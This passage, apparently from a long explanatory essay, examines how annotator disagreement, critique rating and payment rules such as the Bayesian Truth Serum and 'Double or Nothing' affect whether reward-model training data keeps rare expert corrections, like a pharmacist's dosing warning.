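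The filter also excluded 10% of tasks for wide disagreement, and then the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa. In October 2024, a reward model trained on 6,766 of the remaining 7,118 pairs ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. That ranking is now out of date, and it may never have measured nuance well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that improvements on RewardBench beyond a score of about 80% did not consistently carry over to newer tests.

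Agreement with a reward model may partly reflect how easy a difference is to see. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model often gave the rejected answer the higher score, but less often for code. It suggests that missing features and syntax errors are more obvious to both people and reward models. Filtering by agreement would then keep more of the pairs that tend to produce safe corrections.

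### Error, taste and rare insight

When one annotator out of four disagrees, that person may have made a mistake, have different taste, or know something the others don't. The label looks the same in each case. A developer should discard the mistake, might want to record the difference in taste, and should follow the rare insight over the majority.

Some disagreement is noise even within one person. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them. If each choice matches a person's settled view with probability $p$, then

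$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

which gives a $p$ of 0.8, leaving ties aside. Two people with exactly the same settled views would therefore disagree on about a third of comparisons. One dissenting vote is weak evidence of insight, but the same vote from the same person a week later is stronger.

The question format also affects which items annotators disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people judge 720 pairs of answers twice, once by rating each answer and once by choosing between them. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. A filter that removes disputed items after a single round may therefore remove many that annotators would not have disputed in another format.

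Researchers have mostly read the disputed examples to judge whether annotators disagreed because of taste or error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 200 disputed pairs. Three of the researchers then classified 100 new disputed pairs, allowing several causes for each.

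Length was the most common cause of disputes, contributing to 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Other disputes arose because the prompt had more than one sensible reading. For example, when asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another printed a command prompt. Errors in an answer contributed to only 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

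A dispute over a pharmacist's warning would presumably belong with the errors, which some annotators notice and others miss. Disputes involving an error made up roughly 5% or 6% of all pairs in both datasets, when the figures are combined. But a researcher without medical training might notice only that the answer with the warning is longer, and classify the dispute as one about length. In the audit by Yeh and colleagues, the same dispute could be mistaken for mislabelling or a difference in standards. Neither list of causes has a category for an annotator who was right because of knowledge the others lacked.

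Discussion can also reveal such cases, since someone who missed a problem may recognise it once a colleague points it out. Gooding and Mansoor note that the researchers who built the summary dataset agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. That suggests many disagreements came from things people had overlooked, though some people may also have given in to a more forceful colleague, as the Google rater described.

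Reward models can learn to flag annotators' disagreement without explaining it. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, and Zhang and colleagues found that its score gaps were about as large for disputed pairs as for agreed ones. They trained another kind of model to predict an average score and a spread for each answer. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred answer as often as the ordinary model (66% of the time) and was better at spotting disputed pairs. Given one disputed and one agreed pair, it would identify the disputed one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This modest ability could help a developer decide which pairs to send to a specialist.

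Later work still models disagreement, within limits. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes what it considers verifiable labelling errors and represents the remaining differences as a range of possible scores. It treats disagreement as legitimate when annotators agree on which answer is worse but differ over how bad it is. That definition excludes the disagreement of a pharmacist who thinks the majority chose the wrong answer.

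### Written critiques

Critiques contain the reasons that comparisons leave out, but somebody has to judge them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise computer code. The paper gives an example of a version of the safe-correction problem, in which one critique identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another makes two minor quibbles and no mistakes. The second critique would get the higher score if critiques were rated only on accuracy.

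OpenAI's contractors therefore rated several things separately, including whether a critique covered all the serious problems, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs. They also gave an overall rating. Contractors had created the known bugs by inserting subtle mistakes into code written by ChatGPT, and had described each one.

The planted bugs made difficult feedback easier to judge, as contractors agreed more about which critiques were better when they had a description of a real bug. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspected that less consistent ratings had produced a worse reward model. If the same holds in medicine, a generalist told about the dosing problem could recognise a good correction of it, so some of the disagreement over nuanced corrections may come from a lack of information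 and not from the corrections themselves.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. But human critiques had far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs.

Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false ones. OpenAI could adjust this balance by changing how strongly its search for a critique favoured additional comments, but it did not know which setting would produce the best trained model. Testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training, which was too expensive. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts covered about as much as the model alone, with fewer false claims.

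A pay rule can push annotators towards either end of this trade-off. As with corrections, scoring annotators on the share of their comments that are accepted discourages disputed comments, while scoring them on the number accepted, with no penalty for rejected ones, gives them a reason to add nitpicks.

McAleese and colleagues say contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because their reviews were short, and also because of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They did not vary pay, so the short reviews could reflect tiredness, habit or a wish to avoid disputed comments. The study's catch rates are also out of date, since critic models have improved greatly since 2024.

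In another test, OpenAI ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second annotators marked down only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers for the first group. Still, it suggests that annotators often miss problems, and a change in pay alone would not help them see those problems.

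It is also uncertain how much a reward model gains from written reasons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one version to write an explanation before choosing an answer, using their annotators' explanations as examples. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0, and ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 91.5 or higher. RewardBench may not test the distinctions made in the explanations, but the result is a reason to doubt that richer feedback always trains a better model.

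Written criteria, or rubrics, can alert annotators to a problem before they judge an answer. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), each comparison came with its own criterion, and annotators reached fairly high agreement. But the project removed 23% of its samples because their criteria were too vague or too specific, and then 15% because annotators could not agree. A criterion such as "warns patients with weak kidneys" would alert every annotator to the dosing problem, but only if someone thought to write it and a quality check did not reject it as too specific.

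### A possible grading loop

Reward models can help select the questions platforms use to grade annotators, as in the golden-question method that Liu and colleagues tested. If a platform pays or keeps the annotators who give the expected answers, and their labels train the next reward model, that model could repeat the first one's mistakes. This argument combines separate findings, and the effect itself has not been measured.

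The loop begins when a reward model ranks the wrong answer higher with high confidence. In the two-feature example, this happens whenever the answer with better dates is much worse for the patient. Suppose 2 of 20 golden questions are of this kind, and annotators need 18 correct to keep their access. Pharmacists make up 20% of the annotators and give the medically right answer to both faulty questions, which the platform marks as wrong. If pharmacists have a 95% chance of passing each of the other 18 questions, and everyone else has a 95% chance on each of the 20, about 40% of the pharmacists stay on the project, compared with 92% of the others. The pharmacists' share of annotators falls to about 10% after one round and 4% after two. Each new reward model is then trained on labels that contain less of the medical knowledge the first one lacked.

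Two faulty questions in 20 is a pessimistic assumption, though an unscreened list might contain nearly that many. The reward model in that study could disagree with people on up to 10% of comparisons in most datasets, even where it was most certain, though some of those disagreements will have been human errors. Liu and colleagues also suggest having experts screen the candidate questions, which would break the loop if the experts knew about kidneys.

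Developers can also direct new labelling to a reward model's mistakes rather than to cases where it is already confident. Over eight rounds, Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested their reward model against labels that people had carefully verified. Where the model chose the wrong answer, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs for language models to label, with human-labelled examples as a guide. Where it was right with 95% confidence, the system retrieved only one similar pair. This counteracts the loop, but only for mistakes that the human verifiers can recognise.

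A later stage of the same project comes closer to the loop. It used no human annotators and kept existing labels without further checks when the reward model was confident enough in them, so a wrong label that the model was confident in could remain in the next training set. The project is evidence that developers already use one reward model to select data for another, but it does not test what happens when the same model is also used to decide which annotators stay.

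A developer could look for the loop in its own records by having specialists re-examine the golden questions that otherwise accurate annotators most often fail. If the specialists agreed with the annotators, the platform would have been penalising correct answers, and the developer could check whether the next reward model was more confident in the same wrong answers.

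## Payment rules meant to protect nuanced feedback

When a platform pays for agreement, a pharmacist can lose money by reporting a problem that most peers would miss. Several researchers have designed rules meant to reverse this by paying for the part of a report that others did not expect or could not have supplied. Unlike trusted spot checks, most of these rules do not need an evaluator who already knows the right answer.

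### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec, a management professor at MIT, proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004 for survey questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person picks an answer from a list and estimates what share of people will pick each one. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score of an answer as

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

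The score is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, even if few people chose it.

Suppose 100 annotators say whether the medicine answer contains a medical error. The 20 who notice the dosing problem say yes, and expect 20% of people to do the same. The other 80 say no, and expect only 5% to say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is about 6.6%, so "yes" scores log(0.20/0.066), or 1.11. "No" scores −0.14. Under output agreement, "no" would have paid four times as much as "yes".

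The pharmacist doesn't need to know these figures in advance. Having noticed the problem, the pharmacist expects more people to notice it than someone who missed it would expect. The group's average prediction mixes both views, so the pharmacist should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who sees no error can reason the same way about "no". Prelec proved that, under certain conditions, an honest answer has the highest expected score if everyone else is honest.

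The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs, update them correctly and answer in a large group. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, since people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions. For nuanced feedback, the condition most likely to fail is that people who hold an opinion think it more common than others do. An expert who knows how rare their knowledge is may not expect more people to share it than others do. Suppose only 3 of the 100 annotators notice a drug interaction, and they expect 3% to say yes. The other 97 expect 5%, because that is how often annotators usually report errors. "Yes" then scores −0.50 and "no" scores 0.02, so the rule penalizes the rarest knowledge, as several agreement rules do.

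A group can also manipulate the predictions. The full version of the rule also adds or subtracts points for the accuracy of each person's prediction. If the 20 annotators who say yes agree to predict that only 0.1% will say yes, each yes scores 2.17 instead of 1.11. They lose 0.88 for the bad prediction, assuming predictions carry equal weight, but still gain overall. They could do this whether or not the answer contained an error.

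Weaver and Prelec tested the rule by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Some participants were told that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would each earn $25. Among the others, a third chosen at random each received $25. Participants scored by the rule claimed to know fewer invented items and about as many real ones, even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In another experiment, people paid by the rule without any explanation claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so the effect doesn't seem to depend only on being told that honesty pays.

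These participants were tempted to claim knowledge they lacked, whereas the pharmacist is tempted to hide knowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rule can discourage exaggeration, but weak evidence that it would lead the pharmacist to give a kidney warning. The rule had mixed results in the experiments with paid annotators. An MIT laboratory's project page, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists medical diagnosis among the subjects to which researchers are applying the rule.

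### Paying for what an expert adds

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, begin by asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this probably also knows that others will say Florida, and so has a reason to say Florida too if pay depends on agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that experts can predict what less informed people will say, but not the reverse.

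In their scheme, an annotator gives their own answer and can add what a quicker or less expert check would have found. In simplified notation, the payment is

$$\sum_m \alpha_m\, I(\text{own reports};\ \text{peer's answer at level } m \mid \text{peer's answers at lower levels})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about another. The vertical bar means the platform counts only information that the lower-level answers had not already revealed. The price $\alpha_m$ lets the platform pay more for deeper levels, much like a higher rate for nuanced items.

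For the medicine answers, the lower level could be a check of dates and the higher level a check of doses. One version of the scheme compares annotators only on answers that look the same at the lower level, such as those whose dates are all correct. Suppose two pharmacists each report a dosing problem in 20% of these answers and give the same verdict on 90%. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.2² + 0.8²), so each earns the difference, 0.22 per answer, before the price is applied. An annotator who checked only the dates would call all of these answers fine, and would match a pharmacist 80% of the time whether they were judging the same answer or different ones. That annotator would therefore earn nothing.

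This solves two problems with agreement rules. Annotators can't profit from a shared low-effort signal that the platform has included as a lower level. The platform also compares the pharmacist with someone else who has checked the dose, so it no longer matters that most annotators would miss the problem. But at least two people must find the expert check worth doing, so a lone specialist isn't protected.

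Kong and Schoenebeck's proof uses the fact that altering or withholding a report cannot increase the information it shares with someone else's. But their worked example suggests that the payments could be very sensitive to error. Ten people grade essays by length, writing style and quality. Someone who checks only length and style captures almost 99% of the information that a full assessment would share with a peer's. Once those two levels are discounted, judging quality adds 0.0115 units of information, compared with 0.0041 for someone who has checked only style. The platform has to pay about 424 per unit for quality, against 0.56 for style, to make judging quality worthwhile for the two most able graders. An error of 0.005 in estimating the information would then change a payment of 5 by about 2. At those prices, the other eight graders do best not to grade at all.

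A single question has no set of similar items from which to estimate agreement, so annotators also forecast what others will say at each level. They earn more for accurate forecasts and lose points if their forecasts differ from those of people who gave the same answer. If a pharmacist sees the dosing problem but reports that the answer is fine, they would lose points for an honest forecast because it would differ from the generalists' forecasts. If they copied the generalists' forecasts instead, they would earn less because their own would be less accurate.

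Forecasts can also help a developer choose between conflicting labels. Kong and Schoenebeck describe a method by Prelec and colleagues that selects the answer whose actual share most exceeds its average predicted share. In the example with 100 annotators, the average prediction for "yes" is 8% and the actual share is 20%, so the developer would keep "yes", the minority answer that a majority filter would discard.

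Annotators could still defeat the scheme by coordinating on something the platform has not thought to discount. Kong and Schoenebeck's example is the third letter of the third word. The versions that work with few tasks also need the platform to know in advance which kinds of check are deeper. They offer proofs but no experiment, and leave real-world tests to future work.

### Scoring written feedback with a language model

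A kidney warning is usually a sentence or two of free text, not a choice from a list. Schoenebeck and Yu note that rules requiring forecasts are especially hard to apply when the possible answers are complicated. No annotator could assign probabilities to everything a colleague might write, but a language model can assign a probability to any text.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use this to score reviews. The first of their two rules pays for how well one review predicts another review of the same item. The second also gives the language model a summary of the item, such as a paper's abstract:

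$$\log P(\text{peer's review} \mid \text{own review}), \qquad \log P(\text{peer's review} \mid \text{own review, summary})$$

Under the second rule, a review that only repeats the summary adds nothing to the prediction. The rule has a similar aim to the taboo words in the ESP game, but reviewers don't need to see a list of what to avoid.

Suppose the model has read a summary of the medicine answer and puts the chance that a second reviewer will mention kidneys at 1%. After reading the pharmacist's comment, it raises this to 20%, which is the true figure. The pharmacist gains log(0.20/0.01), about 3.0, if the second reviewer does mention kidneys, and loses about 0.2 if not. The average gain is 0.43. Now suppose another annotator corrects the year, which raises the predicted chance of the same correction from 60% to 95%. That annotator gains only 0.33 on average, because the model already expected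 the correction. (Subtracting the model's earlier prediction makes the scores easier to compare and does not alter anyone's incentives.)

If the model's probabilities are right, a true observation never lowers the expected score. A drug interaction that 3% of peers would mention would earn about 0.01, so the pharmacist would have almost no reason to look for it but would lose nothing by reporting it. If the model predicted that 20% of peers would mention the problem when only 1% would, the pharmacist would lose 0.18 on average.

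Lu and colleagues prove that thorough, honest reviewing is close to an equilibrium if the model's predictions are accurate enough, an assumption they call strong. Their rules adapt the original 2005 peer prediction method. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that this method has other equilibria that pay more than honesty, including one in which people ignore what they observed when they report.

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020 and of 1,000 businesses on Yelp. They made reviews worse by deleting every other sentence or point, or by substituting a review of something else. Average scores fell in every case, though one scoring method responded only weakly to points missing from Yelp reviews.

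They also replaced human reviews of papers with reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how far the average score fell.

| Scoring rule | GPT-3.5 review | GPT-4 review | Standard deviation, GPT-4 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstract | 10.0 | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| With the abstract discounted | 9.2 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

The last column shows that individual scores were very noisy. If the differences followed a bell curve, as they roughly did, the human review scored higher than GPT-4's only about 56% of the time under the first rule and 64% under the second. To be 95% sure of ranking the human reviewer higher, a platform would have to compare the two on about 135 papers under the first rule, or about 20 under the second. Both language models are long out of date, so the gap between human and AI reviews may have closed or reversed. The researchers also didn't pay anyone under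 the scheme. They altered existing reviews, which tests whether scores fall when a review gets worse but not whether people write better reviews when paid this way.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, a follow-up by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), tests whether such scores can be raised by simple tricks, such as rephrasing a text, adding empty sentences or making its claims more extreme. It compares several scoring methods on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In one method, a language model judges a text directly against a reference text.

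Another rule, which the researchers devised, splits the reference into separate statements and asks a model whether the text being scored supports each one. It then repeats this with a reference about something unrelated and subtracts the second result from the first. The pharmacist's warning would support a statement in another pharmacist's critique but nothing in a critique of a history essay. "Please check your sources" might support a statement in both, and so earn nothing.

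| Scoring method | Correlation with human ratings of medical answers | Tricks that raised the score, out of 30 tests | Worsened texts not marked down, out of 37 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement, four models | 0.21 to 0.32 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| Word-by-word prediction | 0.11 | 7 | 5 |
| Whole text, unrelated reference subtracted | 0.11 | 0 | 15 |
| Separate statements, unrelated reference subtracted | 0.23 | 0 | 3 |

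Direct judgement agrees best with human ratings but is the easiest to fool. The method seems to matter more than the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was vulnerable as a judge, but no trick worked when the researchers used it with an unrelated reference. One of Lu and colleagues' own methods, which also splits reviews into separate points, had a correlation of only 0.04 on medical answers.

The new method failed on worsened texts in three tests, all of which used fluent responses that a model had written from limited information. In one of these tests, the model wrote medical answers from little more than the question, and the two best-performing judges scored them about one standard deviation higher than the originals. Some of that increase may be deserved, because the originals also came from automatic systems and may have been worse. But it is unclear whether any of these scores can distinguish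 a plausible medical answer from a well-informed one.

Xu and colleagues tested a fixed set of tricks, and acknowledge that someone trying to maximise a score may find others. They did not test listing many plausible complaints in the hope that a peer has made one of them. Lu and colleagues' point-by-point method may encourage this, because it counts only the points in the peer's review and does not deduct for extra points that the peer left out. An annotator could attach ten standard medical caveats to every answer without checking any of them.

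### "Double or Nothing"

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, take almost the opposite approach. They want annotators to skip any question on which their confidence is below a chosen level $T$. A platform mixes $G$ golden questions into the work and pays

$$\text{bonus} = B\,T^{G}\prod_{i=1}^{G} a_i, \qquad a_i = \begin{cases} 1/T & \text{if correct}\\ 1 & \text{if skipped}\\ 0 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

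where $B$ is the largest possible bonus. With a level of 0.8, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25 and a single wrong one cancels it. Someone who is 90% sure expects to multiply the bonus by 1.125 and should answer. Someone who is 60% sure expects to multiply it by 0.75 and should skip. With three golden questions and a maximum of $1, an annotator who skips all three gets 51 cents.

Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives these incentives and also pays the minimum to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong. An annotator whose confidence is exactly $T$ must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

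$$T \times \text{pay if correct} + (1-T) \times \text{pay if wrong} = \text{pay if skipped}$$

With the minimum set to zero, an annotator who gets one golden question wrong and skips the rest is paid zero. By the equation, the pay must still be zero if the annotator answers one of the skipped questions, whether rightly or wrongly, because pay cannot be negative. Repeating this step shows that one mistake must always cancel the whole bonus.

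In nine Mechanical Turk tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription, Shah and Zhou compared this rule with a fixed payment per correct answer. Each task had 35 workers under each rule. Workers under the new rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower cost. On the multiple-choice tasks, majority votes among several workers also usually had fewer errors under the new rule, often less than half as many. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary because workers had little time to learn how the rule worked.

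Those questions all had one correct answer, and a rule that suits them can discourage the judgements that matter here. Under such a rule, a pharmacist who is 60% sure that a dose is misleading should skip the item. If every specialist skips, the developer gets none of these judgements, which are useful in combination. If five specialists are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 specialists, this rises to 85%.

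In Shah and Zhou's simulations, skipping improved the majority vote across five patterns of ability. But the simulations drew each worker's confidence separately for every answer, so when one worker was unsure, others could still be confident. On a hard medical question, most annotators may be unsure at once.

A pharmacist may be 95% sure of the kidney advice but think there is only a 30% chance that it matches the platform's answer key. The pharmacist would then earn more on average by skipping the question, because answering would multiply the bonus by an average of 0.375. If annotators realise that golden questions are always clear cases, they can give uncertain judgements on everything else without risking their bonus, but they can also be careless there.

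Skipping still has some value. Shah and Zhou suggest sending questions that many people skip to an expert, which is better than collecting confident guesses. They also extend the rule to allow several levels of confidence. A platform could, for instance, add a "moderately sure" option that multiplies the bonus by 1.2 for a correct answer and 0.75 for a wrong one. Someone who is 60% sure would then have an expected multiplier of 1.02 and should answer, and the developer could give that judgement less weight. The pharmacist with a 30% chance of matching the key would have an expected multiplier of only 0.885 and should still skip. Confidence levels therefore let annotators express uncertainty, but still discourage them from giving answers they think differ from the key.

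### Explanation, expert time and disputes

"Double or Nothing" is the easiest of these rules to explain. Shah and Zhou tell workers that the reward doubles with each correct golden answer and drops to zero with a wrong one. Weaver and Prelec gave participants no formula, but told them that an MIT professor had recently invented the scoring and published it in the journal *Science*. That assurance might be enough for a single survey, but people who depend on the income will probably want to know why their pay fell. A platform that scores comments with a language model might not be able to tell them.

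Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme uses the most expert time. If pharmacists cost $150 an hour and spend ten minutes on each answer, having a second pharmacist check every answer adds $25 per answer, or $250,000 for 10,000 answers. The specialists may also have to report what less expert people would say. A developer willing to pay for two specialists per answer could instead pay both by the hour and read what they write.

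Each rule is likely to cause a different kind of dispute. Under the full Bayesian Truth Serum, the scores in a group add up to zero, so one annotator can gain only if another loses. A careful reviewer scored by a language model could often lose to a worse one by chance. Under "Double or Nothing", if the answer key is wrong on one of 20 golden questions, a pharmacist who answers that question correctly loses the entire bonus, whereas a score based on the share of correct answers would fall by only five percentage points.

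None of the tests of these rules paid people for feedback on an AI model's answers, where annotators might withhold a kidney warning. Shah and Zhou's test came closest, because it paid for the kind of labels developers use to train machine-learning systems. Some recent research applies peer prediction to the models instead of the annotators. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) analyses a scoring game of this kind, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates one model by how much its answer helps a second model predict a third's.
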